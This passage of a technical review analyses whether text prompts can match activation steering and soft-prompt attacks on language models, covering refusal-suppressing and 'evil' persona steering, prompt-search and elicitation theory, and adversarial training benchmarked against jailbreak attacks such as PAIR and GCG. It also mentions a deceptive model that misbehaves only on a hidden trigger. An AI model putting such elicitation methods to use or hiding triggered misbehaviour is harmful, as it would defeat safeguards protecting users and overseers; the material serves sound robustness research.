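Attention, normalisation and the usual functions inside an MLP are real-analytic, which means that a power series gives their exact value near every point. Combinations of such functions are also real-analytic, so $h$ is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of falling in that set.

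In a model with a single weight $\theta$, the two prompts might lead to the states $\theta$ and $\theta^2$, which are equal only if $\theta$ is exactly 0 or 1. With a ReLU, which isn't analytic, the states might be $\max(0,\theta)$ and $\max(0,2\theta)$. These are equal for every negative $\theta$, so half of all possible weights would produce a collision.

To finish the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, since this shows that $h$ isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, they switch off the attention and MLPs and give those tokens different embeddings. If the prompts first differ earlier, they set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copy its content to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets of measure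 zero has measure zero, so almost all weights separate every pair.

Training could in principle push the weights into the thin set where different prompts produce the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent doesn't do this, because each step may stretch or bend the space of weights but almost never flattens a region of it. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result to the activations after every layer. He warns that the argument doesn't cover clipping or low-precision updates, both common in practice.

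Experiments agree with the theory. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no collisions, which they defined as states less than one millionth apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's and appended every possible next token to each. This gave about 343 billion pairs in a Gemma model with a billion parameters, again without a collision.

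### Reading a prompt back from its activations

If every prompt produces a different state, one can in principle recover the prompt from the state. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the activations at every position of one layer. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so SipIt tries tokens at the first position until one gives the observed activation, then keeps that token and moves on to the second position.

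Recovering a 20-token prompt from GPT-2 takes at most $20 \times 50{,}257$ attempts, or about a million, although there are about $10^{94}$ such prompts. SipIt also uses gradients to rank the tokens it tries. In a test on 100 prompts, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores these activations is in effect storing the user's text.

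SipIt still works with inexact activations if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. It recovered all the tokens in 50 short prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits.

### Three kinds of steering vector

Injectivity alone doesn't determine whether a steered state can equal one produced by text. Mishra and colleagues consider three ways of choosing the steering vector.

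The simplest is to pick it at random. For steering on prompt $s$ to produce the state of another prompt $s'$, the vector $v$ has to satisfy

$$v = \frac{F(s') - F(s)}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. Each $s'$ allows exactly one vector, so at most countably many vectors produce a match, and a random one misses them all with probability 1. This reasoning works for any fixed weights.

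In practice, researchers usually compute a steering vector by subtracting the model's mean activation on one set of prompts from its mean activation on another. Because the vector is built from activations that real prompts produce, adding it could result in exactly the activation of a real prompt. For example, if the vector is the activation of "Love" minus the activation of "Hate", adding it at strength 1 to the activation of "Hate" gives exactly the activation of "Love".

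The second theorem rules out cases like this by requiring at least two prompts in each set, with varying lengths and no position at which all the prompts have the same token. Mishra and colleagues then reuse the zero-set argument. The squared distance between the steered state and the state produced by any candidate prompt is an analytic function of the weights, and they construct weights for which it isn't zero. So for almost all weights, no prompt produces the steered state.

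Prompts in a chat format normally all begin with the same special token, which violates the condition on shared tokens. The proof can probably be repaired, because subtracting one set's mean from the other's tends to cancel whatever the two sets have in common.

In the third theorem, the attacker chooses the vector $v^* = F(s') - F(s)$, which makes the steered state match the target at one position. For almost all weights, the same vector fails at the next position. Suppose the unsteered state is $(1,2)$ and the target is $(3,1)$, so $v^* = (2,-1)$. If the next unsteered state is $(0,4)$ and the next target is $(5,0)$, adding $v^*$ gives $(2,3)$ instead of $(5,0)$. The vector would work at both positions only if the difference between the two runs were exactly the same at both. That is implausible, because Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements show that the shift a real prompt causes varies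 greatly from token to token.

An activation edit that uses a different vector at every layer and position can copy a prompt's states exactly, so none of this applies to activation edits in general.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues looked for matching prompts in three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested two steering vectors on ten prompts each. One suppresses refusal, so the model answers harmful requests, and the other gives the model an "evil" persona.

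Without steering, SipIt recovered the original prompts in all three models. With steering, it failed at the first token every time, because no token in the vocabulary produced an activation close to the steered one. The theorems predict this failure, but the test covers only a small part of the possible prompts, since SipIt assumes the matching prompt has the same length as the original.

They then had the algorithm accept the nearest token at each position, even though it didn't match. In most cases this returned the original prompt, and in the others it returned the prompt with small deviations. The model responded to these prompts as it does without steering. Larger steering strengths didn't lead to other tokens either.

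The token nearest to the steered state may still be far from it. Suppose another token's state is 3 units from the original state, and steering moves the original state 4 units at a right angle to the line between them. The steered state is then 4 units from the original state and 5 from the other token's. If steering is ten times as strong, the distances are 40 and about 40.1, so the original is still the nearest. The result therefore suggests that the steering vectors point in directions unrelated to the differences between tokens.

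#### Longer prompts

Mishra and colleagues tested longer prompts by adding demonstrations of compliance. They ran each model on up to 64 demonstrations, followed by the request and the answer that steering had produced, and compared its activations at the request and answer with those of the steered run. In the small Llama model, the activations moved further from those of the steered run as the number of demonstrations grew, even though the model refused less. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly, and success rates followed different patterns.

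Total distance is a crude measure of whether demonstrations work like steering. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation controls refusal, the natural state is $(0,0)$ and the steered state is $(-4,0)$. Demonstrations that move the activation to $(-4,5)$ have the same effect on refusal as steering, but they increase the distance to the steered state from 4 to 5. A long context changes many things about an activation, so harmless demonstrations would presumably increase the distance too. The experiment shows that these prompts don't reproduce the steered state, but it doesn't rule out that they suppress refusal in the same way.

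#### Prompt optimisation and prefix-tuning

An appendix reports preliminary attempts with other methods. GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, typically produced prompts that quoted part of the steered answer and asked for more text like it. These prompts reproduced neither the steered answer nor its activations. When Mishra and colleagues asked the small Llama model to copy the steered answer, it did so word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones.

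They also tried prefix-tuning with 1 to 15 positions, optimised separately for each request. Neither the prefix nor the real tokens nearest to it reproduced the steered answer. Their theorems don't cover free vectors, and a weak search may well explain this failure. Kuratov and colleagues got a Llama model of the same size to reproduce 512 tokens from a single optimised vector, though in their setup no request came between the vector and the text.

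### What follows from the lack of an exact match

An exact match is such a strict standard that even paraphrases of the same prompt don't meet it. By the injectivity theorem, "The capital of France is" and "France's capital is" almost surely lead to different final activations, even if the model continues both with "Paris". In exact arithmetic, a steering vector of length one billionth is also enough to put the model in a state that no prompt can produce, even if the output stays the same. The theorems therefore don't distinguish an edit that removes a model's refusals from one with no noticeable effect.

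Mishra and colleagues leave to future work the more useful question of whether some prompt comes close enough to the steered state to have the same effect. Some evidence suggests that steered states can be far from natural ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering vectors with the change in a model's activations when it naturally switches from one task to another. The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Steering had little effect when the vectors were only as long as the natural change.

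The same work also casts doubt on whether matching a state at one layer is the right goal. Replacing the activation at a single layer with the natural one for the target task had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at all the remaining layers. Some steering vectors apparently work without recreating the state the model would normally use for the task.

#### Rounding

The theorems assume that activations are exact real numbers, but models usually store them in 16 bits or fewer. In bfloat16, a common format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are $1/128$ apart, so adding 0.001 to 1 changes nothing. If rounding erases a steering vector completely, the original prompt reproduces the "steered" state exactly. Vectors that visibly change a model's behaviour are too large to be erased this way.

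Rounding also weakens the argument from isolated points. There are more possible prompts of 1,932 tokens than the $2^{32{,}768}$ values that a 16-bit activation in Llama-3.2-1B can take, and the model accepts much longer prompts. Some long prompts must therefore share a final activation, whatever the weights. Counting alone no longer rules out a prompt that reaches a particular steered state at a single position, but it doesn't show that one exists. Steering usually changes many positions, and a prompt would have to match all of them at once.

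Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. They repeated their experiments on the small Llama model quantised to four-bit integers. The steered activations were again far from those of any token, and demonstrations again failed to reproduce them.

Rounding the activations themselves to four bits can make the activations of different prompts collide, meaning they become identical. When von Strauss rounded the stored activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, 1,713 pairs from a large sample of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding to eight bits caused no collisions. The rounding was deliberately crude, with one scale for each whole layer, so a better method might cause fewer collisions.

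#### Almost surely

In the second and third theorems, "almost surely" means for almost all possible weights, so neither theorem guarantees its result for a particular model. A computer can store only finitely many weight settings, which together have measure zero. Since the theorems allow exceptions of measure zero, their results could in principle fail for all of these settings. Nothing suggests that they do, but the evidence for real models comes from experiments such as the collision searches. The theorem about random vectors is different because only the vector is random, and the weights can be those of a specific model.

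Some models also fall outside the proofs' assumptions. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 MLPs and sends each token only to the four with the highest scores. A small change in the weights can abruptly change which four a token goes to, so the model isn't an analytic function of its weights, and the proofs would need to be extended to cover it.

#### From states to behaviour

Mishra and colleagues sometimes describe their result more broadly than their theorems justify. In their workshop abstract, they ask whether a prompt can produce steered activation states, and the theorems address only this question. In the full paper, they ask whether a prompt can produce steered behaviour.

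The paper also rightly argues that a successful steering attack doesn't imply that a prompt could do the same. But the theorems don't rule out such a prompt, because a prompt may lead to the same answer through different activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even among steering vectors, many different ones have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. To find out whether text can produce the steered behaviour, researchers have to compare outputs, as Mishra and colleagues do when they measure the success rates of text and steering attacks separately.

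## Can text reach the same behaviour by another route?

Text can often produce the same output as an internal edit, even though it almost never produces the same internal state. In the toy model with $u_{\text{Paris}} = (1,0)$ and $u_{\text{Rome}} = (0,1)$, the output is "Rome" for every final activation whose second number is larger than its first. To match an edit that outputs "Rome", a prompt only has to produce some activation in this large region. For example, an edit might set the activation to $(1,3)$ while a prompt produces $(2, 2.5)$, and both runs would give "Rome".

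This doesn't guarantee that a suitable prompt exists, because the states that text can produce might all lie outside the region. Whether they do depends on the model and the behaviour.

### Forcing the next token

Bhargava and colleagues measured how often a short prompt can determine a model's next token. They took Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens and used automatic search to look for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, made a chosen target the most probable next token. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

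When the target was the token that actually came next in the article, the search succeeded for over 97% of 5,000 passages in every model. This is the easiest kind of target, since a good model already gives the true continuation a fairly high probability. When the targets were the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, down to the least likely token, it succeeded 46% of the time in Falcon-7b.

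Among the random target tokens that the search reached, those that were initially unlikely needed about as many prompt tokens as likely ones. In some cases, four or fewer prompt tokens made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A few prompt tokens may therefore be enough to make a model produce a harmful continuation that it initially gave a tiny probability.

All these percentages are lower bounds, which a better search might raise. Some of the random targets may be among the few tokens that cannot outscore every other token, whatever the final activation. The experiments also cover only one token of output, and Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to later work. A first token can still influence a whole answer, as when Zhu and Zhu's edit led a model to begin with "Sorry" and go on to refuse.

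#### A limit for one attention layer

They also prove a limit in the other direction. Take one position of the request, and let $o$ be its output from an attention layer without a prompt. Let $g$ be the total unnormalised weight of the request's tokens. If $k$ prompt tokens have weights $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and values $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the output becomes

$$\frac{g\,o + \sum_u a_u v_u}{g + \sum_u a_u}$$

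Suppose the attacker wants this to equal some vector $y^*$. Then everything at right angles to $y^*$ has to cancel, so the prompt must supply a contribution as large as $g\,\|o_\perp\|$, where $o_\perp$ is the part of $o$ at right angles to $y^*$. But each prompt token's contribution has a maximum size, because its vector has limited length and the layer's matrices can stretch it only so far. No prompt of $k$ tokens can produce $y^*$ if

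$$\|o_\perp\| > \frac{k}{g}\;\sigma_v M_u \exp\!\left(\frac{\sigma_q \sigma_k M_u M_x}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_v$ are the largest factors by which the query, key and value matrices can stretch a vector, and $M_u$ and $M_x$ are the lengths of the longest prompt vector and the longest request vector.

For example, suppose the request's tokens have total weight 4 and output $(3,2)$, and the attacker wants $(5,0)$. The prompt has to cancel $4 \times 2 = 8$ in the second coordinate. If each prompt token has a weight of at most 3 and a value of length at most 1, it can cancel at most 3, so one or two tokens can't be enough. Three tokens can cancel up to 9, which passes the theorem's test, but they still can't produce $(5,0)$, because the first coordinate would be a weighted average of 3 and numbers no larger than 1. The theorem can therefore rule out a vector,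 but passing its test doesn't prove that the prompt can produce that vector.

The bound is also likely to be loose, since the exponential is calculated as if every prompt token got the largest attention weight the matrices allow. It rules out less as the prompt gets longer, and it applies to a vector inside one layer, not to the text that a whole model produces. There is a wide gap between this limit and the tokens that the search reached.

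### Behaviours that already have some weight in the model

A different theory predicts how long a prompt has to be to bring out a whole behaviour. In a paper that came before their work on steering, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, introduced a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. It gives each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and treats the model as a mixture of two writers:

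$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

$P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before the model reads anything. A prompt $s$ changes the weights by Bayes' rule, so the odds of the bad component become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that is much more likely to come from $P_-$ than from $P_+$ can outweigh even a tiny $\alpha$.

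The main theorem needs two further conditions. The bad component must have an expected score of at most $\gamma < 0$ after any prompt whatsoever. The components must also stay different: when $P_-$ writes a text, the expected log ratio of the two probabilities must be more than $\beta$ for every new sentence, however long the text already is. Some prompt then brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

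$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

Wolf and colleagues estimate that for two behaviours in Llama models, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ could be between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. The bad component would then have an initial weight between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a prompt length of two to seven sentences. The prompt can be this short because each sentence multiplies the bad component's odds by about $e^\beta$.

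#### What non-zero weight means

The theorem holds only under its conditions, so Wolf and colleagues' summary is too broad when it says the theorem applies to any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of exhibiting. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a one-in-a-million chance of being rude, regardless of what the model has read. Rudeness then has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because the model has no persistently rude component. The probability of $n$ rude sentences in a row is $10^{-6n}$, which shrinks too fast for such a component to have any fixed weight $\alpha$.

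Real language models do react to context, so the theorem's account is more plausible for them than for this model. But nobody can extract the components from real models to check whether they meet the theorem's conditions.

Wolf and colleagues therefore used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they fine-tuned to be disagreeable. They gave text sampled from the copy to the original model. As the text got longer, the original model's predictions became more like the copy's, and its agreeableness score turned negative. This happened at a prompt length similar to the three sentences predicted from the fitted curve. The experiment supports the predicted dynamics, but it doesn't show that the chat model contains such a component. It also tested a personality trait and a political attitude, which are milder than harmful instructions.

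In the same experiments, the estimated $\beta$ was about five times as high for the chat model as for the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

#### Defences that lengthen the prompt

In this framework, common defences mean an attacker needs a longer prompt, but a long enough prompt is still guaranteed to work. If the developer puts an instruction to behave well before the user's text, the extra length needed grows roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In the experiment, a default instruction like this delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence.

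In a conversation, the model's own polite replies are evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt. If a developer samples $n$ answers and shows only the best one, this adds $\ln n / \beta$ sentences to the prompt length, which is less than one sentence for 100 answers and $\beta = 5$. All these lengths are sufficient, but shorter prompts may also work.

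### Trading steering for examples

The Bayesian picture also suggests a way to compare steering with text directly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes a model's prior for a concept, such as a certain persona, while examples in the prompt add evidence for it. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, then

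$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a m + w N^{r}$$

Here $b$ is the starting point, $m$ is the steering strength, $a$ is the effect of steering, and $N$ is the number of examples. The constants $w$ and $r$ describe how fast evidence accumulates. Because $r$ is less than 1, each new example counts for less than the one before. Steering acts as a prior because it adds the same amount in every context.

The persona takes over when the sum passes zero, which happens at

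$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b + a m}{w}\right)^{1/r}$$

Suppose $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $w = 1$ and $r = 0.5$. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples. With a steering strength of 1 it needs 16, and with a strength of 2 it needs only 4. Steering it away from the persona with a strength of −1 raises the number to 64. Starting from no examples, a strength of 1 has the same effect as 4 examples and a strength of 3 has the same effect as 36, so matching strong steering with text takes many examples.

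#### The test

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, by showing the model a statement and asking it, yes or no, whether it would say such a thing. They put up to 128 answered examples before the question and varied the steering strength at the layer where steering worked best.

They fitted the four constants for each persona to part of the data and predicted the results at steering strengths they had held out. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 on average for the probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona takes over. Results were similar for two other models of about the same size and for Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples. The formula also worked when the task was to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news.

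The correlations are impressive, but they come only from new strengths for the same personas. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many randomly chosen sets of examples, so the formula doesn't predict whether a particular prompt will work.

The formula fails when steering is too strong. The probability then moves towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt, presumably because the model no longer processes the question properly. In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

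#### Does the same effect mean the same mechanism?

Bigelow and colleagues describe their result as a common mechanism behind prompting and steering, but they have weaker evidence for this than for the formula. They measured only the probability of one of two answers, and very different internal processes can change that probability in the same way.

The additive form is only weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Separate contributions from steering and examples to the last activation would add in the log odds (ignoring normalisation) even if they came from unrelated parts of the network. The fit does make strong interactions between the two unlikely at moderate strengths.

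Measurements of internal states give reasons for doubt. Mishra and colleagues found that demonstrations reduced refusals in a small Llama model but moved its activations further from the steered ones. When Bigelow and colleagues added one example to the prompt, the direction of the steering vector they extracted changed noticeably. They also found that vectors extracted with examples had a weaker effect than vectors of the same length extracted without any, which they can't yet explain.

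An attacker only needs text to produce the same output as steering, not to work by the same mechanism. If the formula held for every behaviour, enough examples could replace any moderate amount of steering, as long as they fitted into the context window. But Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that they expected 128 examples or fewer to bring out almost completely, so their test can't show whether some behaviours respond to steering but not to examples.

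### Why a working prompt can be hard to find

None of these theories gives an attacker a practical way to find the prompt. Wolf and colleagues' proof samples the prompt from a bad component that no one can access, although their fine-tuned copy of the model was a good enough substitute for that component on the behaviours they tested.

A gradient reliably predicts how the loss changes only for small steps, so it can mislead a search that has to jump between tokens. Suppose an embedding is a single number $x$, the attacker wants to minimise $(x-1)^2$, and the vocabulary has tokens at 0 and 3. At 0 the loss is 1 and the slope is −2, so extending the slope to 3 predicts a loss of −5. The actual loss there is 4, which is worse than at 0. A token search therefore has to run the model to test each swap the gradient suggests. With a soft prompt, the attacker could move directly to 1, where the loss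 is 0.

#### Reading a soft prompt as text

A simple way to look for an equivalent text prompt is to optimise a soft prompt and then replace each vector with the nearest token. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that the resulting tokens lose all the performance the soft prompt had gained.

In *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), Khashabi and colleagues hypothesise that, for any chosen text, there is a soft prompt that solves the task almost as well as the best one and whose nearest tokens spell out that text. If so, a soft prompt for one task could look like an instruction to do something entirely different. They also note that soft prompts aren't unique, since training from different random starting points gives different vectors.

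The hypothesis is plausible because very different vectors can have the same nearest token. If a vocabulary has two-dimensional embeddings, with tokens at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, then $(0.1, 0)$ and $(1, 50)$ are both nearest to the first token, although the model may respond to them very differently. With thousands of dimensions, a vector can move in far more directions without changing its nearest token.

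Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (2023), found that soft prompts in practice occupy regions of the embedding space separate from those of natural language, so comparing them with words can be misleading. In an example from an undated project page, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, the tokens nearest to a soft prompt trained to make answers concise were "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of around 0.09. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) That is close to chance. If the token vectors in a model with the dimensions of gpt-oss-20b pointed in random directions, a random vector's best match would have a similarity of about 0.08.

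The same project tried to keep the soft prompt's activations close to those of natural language, then had the model describe the soft prompt. According to *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, the descriptions included real authors, invented narrators and mythical objects, and each captured only part of the behaviour.

#### The best prompt may not look like the task

People who search for prompts by hand usually start from text that resembles the behaviour they want. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that this resemblance can be a poor guide, even when the task is very simple and the search tries every possible prompt.

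One predictor learned from sequences of coin flips in which the coin landed heads either 20% or 70% of the time. The best prompt for making it predict a 70% coin is all heads, rather than 70% heads. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is the 70% one by $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$, while each tail multiplies them by $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. If the odds start even, seven heads and three tails raise them to about 339 to 1. Ten heads raise them to about 276,000 to 1, even though the 70% coin produces ten heads in a row less than 3% of the time.

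Wolf and colleagues' formula has the same consequence for language models. A prompt's effect depends on the ratio $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$, so a prompt can be effective without being a typical example of the bad behaviour, as long as it is much more likely under the bad component than under the good one.

The best prompt therefore depends on the training data. When Wenliang and colleagues trained a predictor on coins with every possible bias instead, the best long prompts for predicting long sequences did have about 70% heads. An attacker who doesn't know a language model's training data can't work out in advance what the best prompt will look like.

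The length of the best prompt is also unpredictable. For a 60% coin, which the two-coin predictor was not trained on, the best prompt could stay short as the length limit increased, then jump to a much longer one. Wenliang and colleagues suspect that earlier studies may have found short prompts to work best partly because they searched too few long ones.

Demonstrations by an expert can also make poor prompts. In another experiment, a model trained on players of varying skill had to choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown odds. The prompt showed eight choices with their outcomes. In the best prompts, the player hardly explored and stuck with the machine that paid out. The model earned more with these prompts than with demonstrations by the most skilled player, which had to be four times as long to work as well.

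With language models, Wenliang and colleagues could no longer try every prompt, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many candidates for eliciting positive or negative film reviews and tested them on GPT-2 and Gemma-3. The best candidate didn't always have the same sentiment as the reviews. The search rarely identified the best candidate with 250 reviews as test data, and it needed about 1,700 to do so half the time.

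These results concern the best prompt, but an attacker can settle for any prompt that works. In the two-coin experiments, many prompts were almost as good as the best one, which is partly why the best was so hard to identify. Some prompts are exactly equivalent. An ideal predictor of coin flips ignores their order, so all 120 arrangements of seven heads and three tails have the same effect. Finding a prompt that works is therefore easier than finding the best one.

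## Do continuous attacks predict which prompt attacks will work?

Continuous attacks only partly predict which prompt attacks will work. If the permitted edits can reproduce every effect a prompt can have, and none of them makes a model comply with a request, then no prompt will make it comply. But researchers rarely have a proof that no edit works. They usually have the results of a search over edits, which are weaker evidence about prompts than they may seem.

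Suppose a prompt is a single number $x$, and a model complies when $x$ is above 5. The vocabulary has tokens at 0, 2 and 4, while an attacker with soft-prompt access can choose any number from 0 to 10. The attacker succeeds with 7, but no token works, so a successful soft prompt doesn't imply that a successful token prompt exists. If the model complied only above 12, no number from 0 to 10 would work, so no token would either.

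Now suppose the model complies only between 6.9 and 7 and its output is flat everywhere else. A gradient search that starts at 2 has no slope to follow, so it doesn't find the edits that work. If the vocabulary had a token at 6.95, a prompt would work too, even though the search over edits failed.

### Describing an input without finding it

The hope of covering all inputs by testing a larger class that is easier to search goes back to relaxed adversarial training. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the method, and Evan Hubinger developed it in a 2019 post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs on which a model behaves badly, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them.

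Random tests can't replace the adversary. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably in $m$ independent tests, assuming that every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand. The probability of at least one failure in the next $n$ uses is then

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean tests, this is about 1% for 10,000 uses and 50% for a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which may not hold if the model can distinguish between them.

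An adversary has trouble triggering bad behaviour that depends on inputs it can't construct. Hubinger takes an example from Christiano, in which a deceptive model behaves badly only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour in training, but the model could easily recognise the factors if someone published them later.

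Christiano's remedy is to let the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it. Such a description is called a pseudo-input, and one example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He requires that behaving acceptably on every pseudo-input still be easy enough for the model, and that the adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists.

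The first condition excludes descriptions like "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave well on such an input. Unlimited activation edits also fail this condition, because an attacker can use them to make almost any model write out the harmful answer. The second condition fails in the toy model with the flat output.

An adversary can also describe a situation with activations. If a model represents somewhere in its residual stream that it has seen the factors, the adversary might be able to set that activation without factoring anything. The forum post *Latent Adversarial Training* builds on relaxed adversarial training but searches over the model's activations. Hubinger thought success would depend mostly on transparency, meaning tools for understanding what a model computes. The methods researchers applied to language models in 2024 use gradients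 instead and don't require anyone to understand the activations.

### Training against nearby vectors

These methods share one training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\hat x \in N(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\hat x), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a harmful request and $y$ for the desired reply. $N(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the adversary may use. The adversary picks the version with the highest loss $\mathcal{L}$, and the developer changes the weights to lower the loss on that version.

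For language models, the loss usually has one term that makes a harmful answer less likely and another that makes a refusal more likely. A third term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to normal. Without it, a model that refused everything could have a very low loss.

In embedding-space adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, the adversary shifts the embeddings of the request:

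$$N(x) = \{\, x + \delta : \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

This set is a ball with radius $\epsilon$ around the request. In latent adversarial training, or LAT, the adversary shifts activations in the residual stream instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted form that needs a harmless and a harmful reply for each request. The adversary shifts the activations to make the harmful reply more likely, and the model learns to give the harmless one anyway.

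The adversary finds $\delta$ by projected gradient descent. Each step moves $\delta$ slightly along the gradient, then shortens it to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. With $\epsilon = 1$, for example, the vector $(3,4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. After a limited number of steps, the developer trains the model with the resulting $\delta$ applied. The model therefore learns to withstand the edits that a short search finds, which may not be the worst edits in the ball.

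Training this way takes much less compute than searching for token sequences. *MixAT* (2025), which combines both approaches, reports training times for a model with 7 billion parameters. Training on automatically found token suffixes takes 128 GPU-hours, compared with about 13 for embedding-space training on the same type of chip. LAT takes less than two hours on a single newer chip.

#### Prompts outside the ball

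A small ball around one request may not contain any other prompt. Suppose a token has the embedding $(0,0)$ and its nearest synonym is at $(3,4)$, a distance of 5. The adversary can't try the synonym with $\epsilon = 1$. It can with $\epsilon = 5$, but the ball then also contains every other token within that distance. Some of those tokens may turn the harmful request into a harmless one that the model ought to answer, and Christiano's first condition is then hard to meet.

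A larger radius $\epsilon$ doesn't help with prompts of a different length. A ball around a ten-token request contains only sequences of ten vectors. If an attacker adds a suffix or puts the request inside a story, the new prompt has more positions, so it lies outside the ball.

In LAT the budget applies to activations, and nothing in the training objective ensures that the new wording shifts them by less than $\epsilon$. Both methods may still protect a model against prompts outside the ball, but only if the model generalises from the edits it trained on, and only experiments can show whether it does.

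### Does the protection carry over to text?

*MixAT* tested this on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Two of the attacks use another language model to rewrite the request. PAP paraphrases it with persuasion techniques, and PAIR revises it repeatedly in response to the target's answers. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) appends an optimised suffix, and human jailbreaks are prompts that people wrote. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B after different kinds of training. The last row is the share of requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeded, and two of those attacks are not in the table.

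| Attack | No extra training | Embedding-space training | LAT (released model) | Training on paraphrases | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| PAP | 45.0 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 67.5 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| GCG | 47.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| Human jailbreaks | 82.5 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| At least one attack | 90.0 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 25.0 |

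Embedding-space training protected well against suffixes and human jailbreaks, although those prompts are longer than the original request and so lie outside the ball. It gave no protection against PAIR. A developer who tested this model only with suffixes and known jailbreaks would have thought it almost safe, even though most of the requests could still be reworded in some way that broke it. Training on paraphrases did nearly the opposite, protecting well against PAP and not at all against GCG.

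The released LAT model did better, with a total of 40%. *MixAT* could not reproduce this result with the published code, and its own LAT model had a total of 67.5%. How well LAT protects a model may therefore depend heavily on training details.

MixAT places the ball around a paraphrase instead of the original request:

$$N(x) = \{\, x' + \delta : x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

where $R(x)$ is a set of paraphrases. Half of the training batches use this set and half use the ordinary ball. A variant that trained on unperturbed paraphrases and the ordinary ball separately had a total success rate of 37.5%, compared with 25% for MixAT, so perturbing the paraphrases seems to help. The training also works better if the adversary keeps attacking the model in its current state. When the team generated all the attacks against the original model instead, the rate rose from 25% to 52.5%.

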